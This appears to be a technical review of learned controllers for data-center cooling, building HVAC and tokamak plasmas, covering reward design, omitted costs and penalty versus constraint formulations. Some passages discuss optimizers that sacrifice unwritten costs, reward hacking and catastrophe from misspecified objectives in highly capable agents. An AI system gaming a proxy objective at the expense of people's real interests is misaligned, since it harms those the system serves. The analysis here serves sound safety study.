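# Objectives and Limits for Learned Control of Data-Center Cooling, Buildings and Fusion Plasmas

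## The three kinds of plant and what a learned controller does in them

A learned controller is software that chooses commands for a physical installation using a model or rule fitted to data, whereas older controllers follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Control engineers call the installation the plant. Learned controllers have run on three kinds of plant: the chilled-water plants that cool data centers and large buildings, the heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) systems of buildings, and tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines used to study nuclear fusion. In each case, people specify an objective and some limits, and the controller looks for the commands that score best. What it can save or damage depends on the machinery and on which commands it may give.

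### Chiller plants

A large building usually gets rid of its heat through two loops of water. Cold water in the first loop flows past the air or equipment that needs cooling, warms up, and returns to the chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine. The chiller moves the heat into the second loop, the condenser water. Pumps send that water to a cooling tower outdoors, where part of it evaporates and carries the heat away. *WaterSense at Work* (2023), a manual from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives typical temperatures. The chilled water leaves the chiller at 38 to 45°F (3 to 7°C) and returns 10 to 20°F warmer. The condenser water enters the chiller at 80 to 85°F (27 to 29°C) and warms by about as much. The tower evaporates roughly two gallons of water an hour for each ton of cooling (about 3.5 kilowatts of heat).

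A chiller uses less electricity when its chilled water and condenser water are closer in temperature. An operator can save chiller power by running the chilled water warmer or the condenser water colder. But warmer chilled water removes less heat and moisture from the air, and colder condenser water requires more fan power at the tower. The best compromise depends on the weather and the load. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the chillers' compressors and cool with outside air, which engineers call free cooling.

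*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems supplier Trane tested on two commercial chiller plants. At one of them, it issued twelve commands every five minutes. These included a water temperature for each of three chillers (40 to 52°F), a temperature for the cooling tower, flow and pressure targets for the pumps, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run.

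### The air side

In a building, the chilled water cools air inside an air handler, a large cabinet with a fan, a filter and coils for heating and cooling. Adjustable flaps called dampers set how much outdoor air mixes with the air returning from the rooms. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives the temperature of the mixture as a weighted average. With one fifth outdoor air at 35°C and the rest returning at 24°C, the coil receives air at 26.2°C. If the outdoor share rises to two fifths, the coil receives air at 28.4°C, so bringing in more outdoor air on a hot day uses more energy.

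Ducts carry the conditioned air to zones, which are parts of the building that one controller can serve, such as a classroom. Air usually enters each zone through a box with its own damper. PNNL, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, distinguishes three modes for a common type of box. The box varies the airflow when the zone needs cooling, reheats the air when the zone needs heat, and otherwise lets through only the minimum flow that ventilation requires. A controller on the air side can change zone temperatures, the temperature of the supply air, the pressure in the ducts (which governs fan speed) and the damper positions. Room temperature and carbon dioxide levels change slowly, so the controller has several minutes between commands.

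Data centers also have an air side, with servers in place of occupants. Racks stand in rows between cold and hot aisles, and the servers draw air from the cold aisles and blow it into the hot ones. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that regulated the temperature and airflow on a server floor at Google. It set the fan speed and water-valve opening of every air handler every 30 seconds.

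### Tokamaks

A tokamak holds a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms, inside a hollow ring. Magnetic fields keep the plasma off the walls. *Magnets and Structures*, from ITER, the large international tokamak in France, lists three main sets of coils. Eighteen upright coils produce the field that confines the plasma, six horizontal rings position and shape it, and a central solenoid drives most of the electric current in the plasma. That current can reach millions of amperes, which the US Department of Energy (DOE) compares to the most powerful bolts of lightning.

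Physicists choose the plasma's current, position and cross-sectional shape. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better, but it is less stable and tends to run away upward or downward. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained controllers for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne whose vessel is 1.5 meters high. In one experiment the instability grew at more than 1.4 kilohertz, so a small vertical drift would nearly triple in about 0.7 milliseconds. The controller sent new voltages for 19 coils every 0.1 milliseconds, which gave it about seven chances to react in that time. A stretched plasma therefore tolerates much less delay in its commands than a building does.

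### Setpoints and direct commands

Most learned controllers for cooling are supervisory. They choose setpoints, which are target values such as "chilled water at 44°F", and a lower control loop then works to reach them. The lower loop is typically a PID controller, which adjusts a valve or a motor based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Supervisory control leaves these existing loops in place. In the commercial trials, the building management system also ran its own safety checks on each command and could alter it before it reached the equipment.

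Direct actuation removes the lower control loop. The usual tokamak controller combines coil currents that engineers compute in advance, separate PID loops for the plasma's position and current, and often an outer loop that estimates the plasma's shape in real time and corrects it. Degrave and colleagues replaced this combination with a single neural network that reads the sensors and outputs voltages. The Google server-floor controller also used direct actuation, since it moved fans and valves itself, but its pace was closer to that of a chiller plant.

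| Plant | What the controller commands | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller plant (Luo and colleagues) | Setpoints for temperature, flow and pressure; number of machines running | 5 minutes |
| Building zones (Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues) | Setpoints for air temperature, airflow and dampers | Several minutes |
| Server floor (Lazic and colleagues) | Fan speeds and valve openings | 30 seconds |
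| TCV tokamak (Degrave and colleagues) | Voltages of 19 coils | 0.1 milliseconds |

### Reward, policy and return

Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary for all of this. The state is what the controller knows about the plant at a given moment, in practice a list of sensor readings. The action is the command it sends. The reward is a number that says how good the latest time step was. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the learner seeks the policy with the highest expected return:

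$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step counted, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over possible weather, load and plant behavior while the controller follows policy $\pi$.

For the commercial chiller plants, the reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in five minutes. For TCV, the reward combined measures of how close the plasma came to each of several targets, with a penalty for reaching states the designers wanted to avoid.

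The horizon $T$ is also part of the objective. Luo and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 and had their networks predict energy use over the next 15 minutes, partly because facility managers found a fixed horizon easier to understand than a discount factor. When the controller chooses a command, it therefore doesn't account for energy the command will waste an hour later.

### Three ways to choose a command

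Most chiller plants use rule-based control. Engineers program a "sequence of operations", a list of rules for when to start each machine and which setpoints to give it. Operators can read the rules and predict their effects. But nobody can work out the best setpoints for every combination of weather, load and equipment condition, so the rules stay coarse. At one of the commercial sites, the rules held the condenser-water setpoint constant, while the learned controller picked lower values on average and shifted work from the chillers to the cooling tower.

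At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to search for the series of commands predicted to minimize an objective. It carries out only the first command, then plans again from fresh measurements, which keeps the model's errors from accumulating. On the Google server floor, the objective was a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target temperatures and pressures and squared fan and valve effort. Luo and colleagues object that MPC needs a detailed physical model that has to be built and maintained for each building. That is true of much MPC, but the server-floor controller used a simple linear model that it learned from a few hours of data.

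Reinforcement learning improves a policy from experience of the reward, and it can take very different forms. The chiller controller used networks to predict energy use. At each step it considered up to 100,000 candidate commands and discarded those that broke a limit or seemed likely to. It then added a penalty to commands whose predicted effects were uncertain, and usually sent the one with the lowest predicted energy use after the penalty. The TCV controller used a network to choose voltages directly, without searching through candidates while it ran. During training, a large network, the critic, learned to estimate future reward, and a small one, the actor, learned to choose voltages that the critic rated highly. Only the actor ran on the tokamak, because the critic was too slow.

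The boundary between the last two approaches is blurry. Lazic and colleagues call their MPC an application of reinforcement learning, and a chiller controller that predicts the results of many commands and picks the best one looks much like MPC with a very short plan. This is why people disagree about how to classify the best-known system, which has run cooling in Google's data centers. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that its neural networks predict how possible actions will affect future energy use, and that the system then selects actions that minimize that use within safety constraints. They never use the words "reinforcement learning", and they give no reward formula or training procedure. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, therefore declines to count it as confirmed reinforcement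 learning until a public primary source establishes that it is. But Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind and Google, call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the data-center one. This is decent evidence that the earlier system also used reinforcement learning, though it doesn't describe how that system worked. The label probably matters less than the dispute suggests, since the published objective is to minimize energy use within the constraints under either name.

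### Simulators and plant logs

Degrave and colleagues trained their controller by trial and error in a simulator, where a plasma can hit the wall thousands of times without damaging a real machine. The simulator solves the equations for the plasma's shape and for the currents in the coils. During training, they added sensor noise and delays and varied the plasma's properties so that the network would not depend on one exact version of the physics. A policy trained this way may still learn things that hold only in the simulator, so the team used penalties and early termination to keep it away from regions where they knew the simulation was poor. They then ran the network on TCV with no further tuning.

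No accurate simulator existed for the commercial chiller plants, so the controller learned from the plants' own records. At one reading every five minutes, a plant yields about 300 examples a day. The old logs came from rule-based controllers, which issue the same command in the same situation, so they held almost no information about what a different command would have done. The first models predicted everything from the plant's state and made no use of the commands. The team eventually trained only on data from periods when the learned controller was running the plant, although the old logs were about ten times larger.

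The server-floor work gives a rough estimate of how much deliberate variation in the training data helps. Lazic and colleagues trained one model on a week of logs from the existing PID controllers and another on three hours of deliberate random variation within a safe range, then let each run the floor for about a day. When temperatures and pressures were near their targets, the model trained on the logs cost about 7 percent more in fan power and water, despite having 56 times as much data. One day per model is a short test, but the result points the same way as those from the chiller plants. Learning from a real plant therefore means experimenting on it, and someone has to decide how far the experiments may go.

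### What a saving is measured against

An energy saving is measured against a baseline, which is the energy another controller used or would have used, so it depends on how good that controller was. Luo and colleagues report savings of about 9 and 13 percent at their two sites. They alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules, discarded the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. Trane had tuned the rules beforehand, so the same learned controller might save more against an ordinary, neglected plant. Gamble and Gao report an improvement that grew from 12 to around 30 percent over nine months, but their baseline was the data centers' own performance before the system took over. They averaged over twelve months, which evens out the seasons but does not remove the effect of any other changes in equipment or load since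 the baseline period. The two sets of figures are therefore not evidence that the Google system was two or three times better.

The tokamak result is measured by how far the plasma strayed from its targets, rather than by any saving. Degrave and colleagues stress that a learned controller takes less effort to design for each new plasma shape than a conventional one.

### Who writes the objective and the limits

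People set both the objectives and the limits for the learning algorithm. At the chiller plants, facility managers and Trane's engineers drew up the limits with the DeepMind and Google team. The managers had never had to state their requirements as inequalities before. In Google's data centers, the operators define a list of safety constraints, and the local control system has a second set. On the server floor, engineers chose the target temperatures and the weights in the cost function. On TCV, the designer of each experiment, in effect a physicist with a particular plasma in mind, picks the targets and the terms of the reward. Degrave and colleagues recommend specifying as little as possible in the reward, because this gives the algorithm more ways to reach the goal. Those can include ways the designer would have ruled out if anyone had thought of them.

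## When a controller gives up a cost that nobody wrote down

The people who run a plant care about many costs, such as energy, discomfort, stale air and worn compressors. Call these costs $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and let $w_i$ be the weight each deserves. The controller instead minimizes $\sum_i \hat w_i \hat c_i$, subject to limits of the form $\hat c_i \le \ell_i$ on some of the costs. The hats mark what someone wrote into the objective or what a sensor recorded. The controller's version can omit or misstate a cost in four ways.

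| Notion | What holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted cost | $\hat w_i = 0$, and no limit covers $c_i$ | A controller rewarded only for energy and temperature brings in less fresh air on a hot day |
| Underpriced cost | $\hat w_i > 0$, but too small to protect $c_i$ | An overheated afternoon costs less reward than the electricity that would prevent it |
| Displaced cost | $\hat c_i$ covers only part of $c_i$, and the cost moves to the other part | Warmer supply air saves chiller power, but the servers' own fans, which count as computing load, speed up |
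| Mismeasured limit | $\hat c_i \le \ell_i$, but $c_i > \ell_i$ | Under a limit of 45°F, a drifting sensor reads 44°F when the water is at 47°F |

If the objective omits a cost, engineers can add a term for it, and if it gives a cost too little weight, they can raise the weight. If the controller shifts a cost to somewhere the metric doesn't cover, they need a broader metric. If a sensor mismeasures a limit, they need a better sensor, because changing the reward won't correct the reading.

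Whether a cost is omitted or underweighted depends on how the reward is specified as well as on the harm. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) cites earlier work on the losses from switching heat pumps on and off, and concludes that the number of starts should be a control objective. A reward with no term for starts omits that cost, and one with a token term gives it too little weight. A cost's category can also change with the time of day. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, trained controllers on sbsim, a simulator calibrated to a two-story office building in California. Its reward gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and energy cost and carbon 0.4 each. But the comfort term is zero whenever the zones are unoccupied, whatever their temperature, so a cold building at night is an omitted cost.

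### Costs that move next door

When a controller shifts costs elsewhere, the shift is easy to miss because the savings on the chosen meter are real. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, worked out what happens when a new controller runs only some of a building's zones. If the controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the neighboring rooms, which then need more heating. They simulated five very cold days in a two-zone building in Indiana. Heating the controlled zone cost \$8.34 instead of \$10.17, an apparent saving of \$1.83, or 18 percent. Heating the other zone cost \$1.21 more, so the building as a whole saved \$0.62, or about 1.5 percent.

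They also proved a general formula for the error. When heat flow is proportional to temperature difference, cost is proportional to heating load, and prices are uniform across the two zones and change slowly, the error relative to the true saving is

$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ measures how easily heat passes between the two zones and $\alpha_{10}$ how easily it passes from the controlled zone to the outdoors. In the example the ratio was 2, so the formula predicts an overestimate of 200 percent, and the simulation gave 195. For a room with no outside wall, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the whole apparent saving is fictitious.

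A controller can also shift a cost to a later time, when it counts for less. Li and Zhang found that sbsim multiplied the learner's discount factor of 0.99 by a second factor of 0.9, so each five-minute step counted only 0.891 times as much as the one before. A cost that arrives three hours later counts for less than 2 percent of its value. Correcting this barely changed the simulated energy bill, so the short horizon probably left out little in that case, though it could leave out a lot in a building that stores heat overnight.

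### The argument, premise by premise

The general worry is that an optimizer sheds whatever its objective leaves out. As an argument about a plant, it has four premises:

1. The cost appears in neither the reward nor the constraints.
2. Some command available to the controller affects it.
3. Making it worse improves the objective.
4. The baseline controller had protected it, perhaps only by habit.

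If all four premises hold and the search is good enough to find the command, the cost should rise when the learned controller takes over. The size of the increase doesn't follow from this argument, and each premise can fail.

Showing that nobody wrote a cost down requires checking every layer of the control system, not just the reward formula. Luo and colleagues left comfort and safe operation out of their energy-only reward but imposed them as constraints. The building management system or a lower control loop may also impose a limit, such as a minimum airflow.

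It can be just as hard to see whether a command affects the cost. A controller that sets only water temperatures can still change the humidity in the rooms, because warmer chilled water removes less moisture from their air. A list of a controller's commands is therefore a poor guide to the costs they can affect.

The third premise often fails because many baseline controllers waste energy. Li and Zhang ran a policy that held both of the simulated office's setpoints at their lowest permitted values all day, regardless of comfort. It cost \$35.51 a day, against \$41.27 for the building's usual schedule, and caused no comfort violations. The usual schedule had been heating water to 350 K (77°C) in working hours, although 310 K (37°C) was enough for a Californian July. In that building, on that day, an objective with no comfort term would have led to the same commands.

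This result comes from one mild day in a simulator. Li and Zhang expect the boiler to become necessary in colder climates, where the cheapest commands would no longer keep people comfortable. More generally, while a controller is removing waste, a quantity left out of the objective can hold steady or improve along with it. Once the waste is gone, further savings have to come from something else, which may be that quantity. Good comfort figures from a cautious first version are therefore weak evidence that a later version that saves more will also keep people comfortable.

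The baseline controller often protects against unwritten costs by accident. The hot water in the simulated office was 40 K warmer than it needed to be, which is wasteful in July but might be useful protection on a freezing morning. An engineer can't tell from the schedule whether anyone chose that margin for a reason. If the baseline already neglected a cost, that cost still matters, but the learned controller didn't cause it.

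Training can fail to reach the minimum cost. Li and Zhang's standard learner started with 1,440 recorded steps from the old schedule and settled at \$37.18 a day. A learner that started with no records reached \$35.57, almost the minimum. Old data can thus keep a controller close to the old schedule, including any useful features it had. The choice of algorithm may have a similar effect. In simulated heat-pump control, *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* reports that one family of learning algorithms favors smooth operation by itself. An engineer who improves the training may remove this kind of protection without noticing.

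### The incomplete-objective theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the worry into mathematics. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, all of them good things. A cost in a plant then becomes a shortage of some attribute, such as fresh air or remaining compressor life. They assume the following:

- People's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
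- A state is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing, and if each attribute is at or above a floor $b_i$. Past some point, more of one attribute means less of another.
- The agent has a fixed proxy for utility, which rises strictly with $J < L$ of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The agent changes the world gradually, through feasible states, and pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

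Their first theorem states that if this process settles at a state $s^*$, every ignored attribute is at its floor, $s^*_k = b_k$. The proof is by contradiction. If an ignored attribute were above its floor at $s^*$, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so $s^*$ would not be the best state.

An attribute at its floor is only sometimes a disaster, and the second theorem gives the condition. The set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ must be compact for every $u$. Loosely, moving the state far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Then, for any level of utility, optimizing the proxy drives utility to that level or below if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. Conversely, if this guarantee holds for every such proxy, the sets are compact.

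The condition on the floor matters because, when goods have a minimum, maximizing a proxy can either lower or raise utility. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, $x$ and $y$, that can't fall below zero, where $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and utility is $x + y$. An agent that maximizes only $x$ ends with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent started at $(3, 3)$, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at $(2, 2)$, even though it gave up all of $y$. Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, though a proxy can clearly cause harm without unlimited losses.

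### What is left of it in a plant with bounded setpoints

Several assumptions don't hold in an ordinary plant. Bounded setpoints and a minimum airflow raise the floors, so the loss is no longer unlimited, as it is in the second theorem. A hard constraint that the plant can meet raises a floor further.

The first theorem also assumes that the agent can lower any ignored attribute separately and use the freed resources to improve others. A controller with two setpoints can't adjust humidity, comfort and pump wear independently. In Li and Zhang's simulated office, the cheapest commands left comfort intact, whereas the theorem has an ignored attribute falling to its minimum. Real controllers also stop well short of a perfect optimum, and their engineers revise the objective along the way. The reviewers' summary from NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, lists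 applicability to real settings among their concerns.

Bounded commands can still cause large harms. A tokamak controller with bounded voltages can lose the plasma, and compressor wear adds up over years of setpoints within the allowed range.

Neth offers a condition that suits plants better, called Actual Balance, which doesn't rely on infinities. It requires that some ignored attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimizing the proxy eventually does worse than doing nothing. The condition suggests a practical check, in which an engineer finds the worst value of the omitted quantity that the permitted commands could produce and asks whether any energy saving would make up for it. If none would, the quantity needs a limit.

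*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier result to objectives that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates, as when a cost is given too little weight. The new result covers bounded sets of feasible states, so it fits a plant more closely than the earlier one. The optimizer reaches a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, but some set of wrong trade-offs leads to each such state, including the one people like least. The paper proves that these bad objectives exist but does not address how likely an engineer is to write one.

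Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom in which workers shift effort toward the tasks their employer can measure. When total effort is fixed, unmeasured dimensions get at most the ideal amount, and typically less. But a learned controller could fall short of that ideal and still handle a factor missing from its objective better than the old rules did.

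*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how the harm from a misspecified objective depends on the agent's capability. In its model, a very capable agent with such an objective causes a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The concern is with superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than a chiller controller, but the model is consistent with the simulated office, where the early savings were harmless.

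Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the ignored attributes constant or letting people update the proxy at regular intervals. Neth objects that both remedies require people to track attributes they often left out because they were hard to measure. This is a serious problem for human welfare in general but a smaller one for a building, where a carbon dioxide sensor or a counter of compressor starts can supply many of the missing measurements.

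### Three grades of evidence

Claims about what learned controllers gave up rest on three grades of evidence. A claim is *measured in a real plant* if instruments recorded the quantity while the learned controller was running, ideally alongside a measured baseline. It is *shown in simulation* if a model of the plant computed the quantity. It is *inferred from the specification* if the reward, limits and physics suggest an effect that nobody has measured or simulated. Each claim has its own grade because one trial can provide a measured energy saving but only an inference about wear.

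Simulation and measurement can give quite different impressions of the same controller. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues review work by Silvestri and colleagues on a building that is heated and cooled through its own structure. In simulation, the learned controller matched an ideal MPC on temperature but used 29 percent more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68 percent over the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. The results are compatible because the comparison controllers differ, but either result alone would mislead a reader.

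Measurement in a real plant is the highest grade of evidence, but it can still miss a cost that the controller has shifted elsewhere. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings. According to Khabbazi and Kircher, 46 of those papers covered control of only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent zones when reporting savings. Similarly, for houses, *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) found only two earlier studies that ran for more than two weeks, used a measured baseline, and either controlled the whole building or corrected for adjacent rooms.

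Often there is no measurement at all. If nobody installed a sensor, the record is equally empty whether or not harm occurred:

$$P(\text{no record} \mid \text{harm}) = P(\text{no record} \mid \text{no harm}) = 1$$

If no sensor measured a harm, then by Bayes' rule the empty record doesn't change the odds of harm estimated from the physics and the specification. Operators and critics therefore can't cite it as evidence of safety or concealment. Complaints can partly substitute for sensors, but only for harms that people notice. If office workers don't complain, that is some evidence that the rooms weren't too hot, but almost none about carbon dioxide, which nobody can smell.

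## Limits as penalties and limits as constraints

Once a plant has a sensor for some cost and people have agreed on a threshold, they still have to decide how strictly the controller must respect it. They can put a price on crossing the threshold, so that the controller crosses it whenever the energy saving is worth more than the price. Or they can forbid crossing it at any price. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote both versions for the same heated house. Let $\ell_k$ be the energy cost of time step $k$, and let $c_k$ be the number of degrees by which the room temperature lies outside the comfort band. Inside the band, $c_k$ is zero. The soft formulation is

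$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \left(\ell_k + w\,c_k\right)\right], \qquad w > 0$$

and the hard formulation is

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \ell_k\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_k = 0 \text{ for every } k.$$

The weight $w$ sets the trade-off between energy and discomfort. The hard formulation needs no such weight, but its limits can't always be met. If a room is at 17°C when the band starts at 21°C, no heating command will close the gap in the next fifteen minutes. In MPC, the optimizer then has no feasible plan to return. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, point out that this leaves the plant running without feedback control.

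Limits on commands rarely cause this problem, because a controller can keep a valve between closed and fully open whatever the weather. *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees* (Zeilinger, Morari and Jones, 2014) therefore keeps every limit on the commands hard and softens the limits on the plant's state, such as its temperatures. Dropping the state limits from part of the plan until a solution exists is a crude alternative that can cause large violations the designer cannot tune. The usual method adds a slack variable $s \ge 0$ to each state limit, so that the planned temperature may fall to $T_{\min} - s$, and penalizes $s$ in the objective. A designer who wants a hard comfort limit in MPC therefore usually gets a soft one with a large weight.

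### How large the weight has to be

Suppose each degree that a room falls below its band saves 0.05 units of cost. With a linear penalty of $w$ per degree, a violation of $v$ degrees changes the total cost by $(w - 0.05)\,v$. At $w = 0.04$, each degree of violation lowers the total cost by 0.01 units, so the controller lets the temperature fall as far as it will go. At $w = 0.06$, each degree raises the total cost by 0.01 units, so the controller holds the limit exactly.

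A quadratic penalty changes the total by $w v^2 - 0.05\,v$, which is lowest at $v = 0.05/(2w)$. This value is never zero, because the first hundredth of a degree adds almost nothing to a squared penalty but still saves energy.

| Weight $w$ | Violation, linear penalty | Violation, quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | As large as the plant allows | 0.63 K |
| 0.06 | None | 0.42 K |
| 0.1 | None | 0.25 K |
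| 1 | None | 0.025 K |

The critical value, 0.05, is the Lagrange multiplier of the hard limit, meaning the amount by which the best achievable cost would improve if someone relaxed the limit by one degree. A general theorem covers problems with many limits. As Wu and Braatz state it for MPC with a linear model and a quadratic cost, suppose the hard problem has a solution with multipliers $\zeta^*_1, \dots, \zeta^*_n$. Then a linear penalty gives exactly the same solution if its weight satisfies

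$$\rho > \max_i |\zeta_i^*|.$$

Engineers call a linear penalty exact when a finite weight is enough to produce the same plan as a hard limit. A quadratic penalty would need an infinite weight to do this. If no plan can satisfy the hard limit, the linear penalty still produces a plan, and the violation approaches the smallest possible as the weight grows.

The theorem is hard to apply in practice because the multipliers are not known in advance. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, showed how to calculate a sufficient weight by solving a series of linear programs, but Wu and Braatz find the method complicated and suggest tuning the weight like any other. The multipliers also change with the weather, so a comfort penalty can become too small even if nobody changes the reward. If the same degree saves 0.08 units on a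 colder day, a weight of 0.06 that held the limit the day before will no longer hold it.

*Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) notes that a large enough penalty weight dominates the objective so much that the optimizer can't detect changes in the original cost. It would then not favor a lower-cost plan over a higher-cost one. Even an exact penalty enforces the limit only in the model's forecast, so the real room can still exceed it if the weather differs from the forecast.

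### Learning the weight during training

Reinforcement learners usually approach a hard limit through a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a running cost and a bound $d$ on it:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

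Here $J_r$ is the expected return, and $J_c$ is the expected sum of the violations $c_k$, with later ones discounted. A Lagrangian learner turns this into a single objective, $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, and alternates between two updates. It improves the policy at the current multiplier $\lambda$, and then it adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\right)$$

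$\hat J_c$ is the learner's estimate of the expected violation, $\eta$ is a step size, and "clip" keeps the result between zero and a cap. With $\eta = 0.01$, an estimated violation of 8 and a bound $d$ of 5, the multiplier rises by 0.03. It keeps rising while the estimated violation is above the bound, and falls when the estimate is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violation. The engineer chooses $d$, in units of discomfort, and training determines the multiplier.

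The bound applies to an expected sum, so it doesn't protect any single hour. Suppose the bound allows 30 kelvin-hours (K h) a month, with no discounting. A policy can comply by spending 1 K h every day, or by staying within the temperature limit for 29 days and leaving the rooms 5 K too cold for six hours on the thirtieth. It can even leave the rooms very cold throughout a rare winter, provided the average over all winters stays within the bound. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, object to CMDPs on these grounds and train a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. In principle, setting $d = 0$ also solves the problem, because violations can't be negative, so their expected sum is zero only if the policy practically never violates the limit. But this works only if the plant is capable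 of staying within the limit.

Multipliers also tend to oscillate because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, they lag behind the policy. A multiplier keeps growing while violations persist, so by the time the policy meets the limit, the multiplier is too high and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls for too long, and violations return. Some learning algorithms damp these swings with a PID rule like those used to control valves and motors, but Zhang and colleagues report that this adds settings to tune and often does no better than the plain update.

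Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small problem that no fixed weights can solve. An agent moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much of the remaining time as possible in the third. Suppose it earns a fixed reward for time in each place. If one of the two required places earns more, the best policy neglects the other. If they earn the same, a policy that neglects one of them scores at least as well as a policy that meets both requirements. Freezing the multipliers after training doesn't help, since frozen multipliers are fixed weights. Updating them while the policy runs solves the problem, because the agent then turns to whichever required place it has visited too little. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the requirements then hold in the long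 run with probability one, provided that some policy can meet them all by a margin.

### One simulated house, twelve weights

Liebeskind and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the formulation from that of the algorithm, because earlier comparisons of MPC with reinforcement learning had given each method only one formulation. They used a single-zone house in Brussels from BOPTEST, a standard collection of simulated buildings for testing controllers. The house has 192 m² of floor, underfloor heating, a 15 kW heat pump and no cooling. Every 15 minutes the controller sets how hard the compressor works. The comfort band is centered on 22.5°C. Depending on the test period, it extends 0.5 to 3 K either way when the family is home and 3 to 10 K when the house is empty.

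They ran the soft formulation with MPC and two common learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), each at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. For the hard formulation, they gave MPC a linear penalty with a weight of 1,000 and used Lagrangian versions of the two learning algorithms with $d = 0$ and a cap of 100 on the multiplier. They tuned each learning algorithm with 128 trials, separately for each weight, and then trained it from five random starting points. The results are averages over three two-week periods outside the summer.

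The weights are easier to judge when converted to electricity use. Given how the study scales its two terms, a weight of $w$ makes one kelvin-hour outside the band count as much as $4w$ kWh for this house. That is 0.08 kWh at the lowest weight and 8 kWh at the highest.

At the low end, the best policy was not to heat at all, which produced a violation of 2,390 K h, or an average of about 7 K outside the band for the whole two weeks. This is the worked example at $w = 0.04$, where a linear penalty below the threshold does not enforce the limit at all. MPC began to heat between $w = 0.07$ and $0.107$, and the learners began at lower weights. Someone choosing a weight by guesswork could easily land in this range. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review by Togashi that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

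| Controller | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing PI controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Soft MPC, $w = 2$ | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Soft SAC, $w = 2$ | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| Soft DDPG, $w = 2$ | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| Hard MPC | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Lagrangian SAC | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| Lagrangian DDPG | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| Soft SAC, $w = 100$ | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| Soft DDPG, $w = 100$ | 2.83 | 5.2 |

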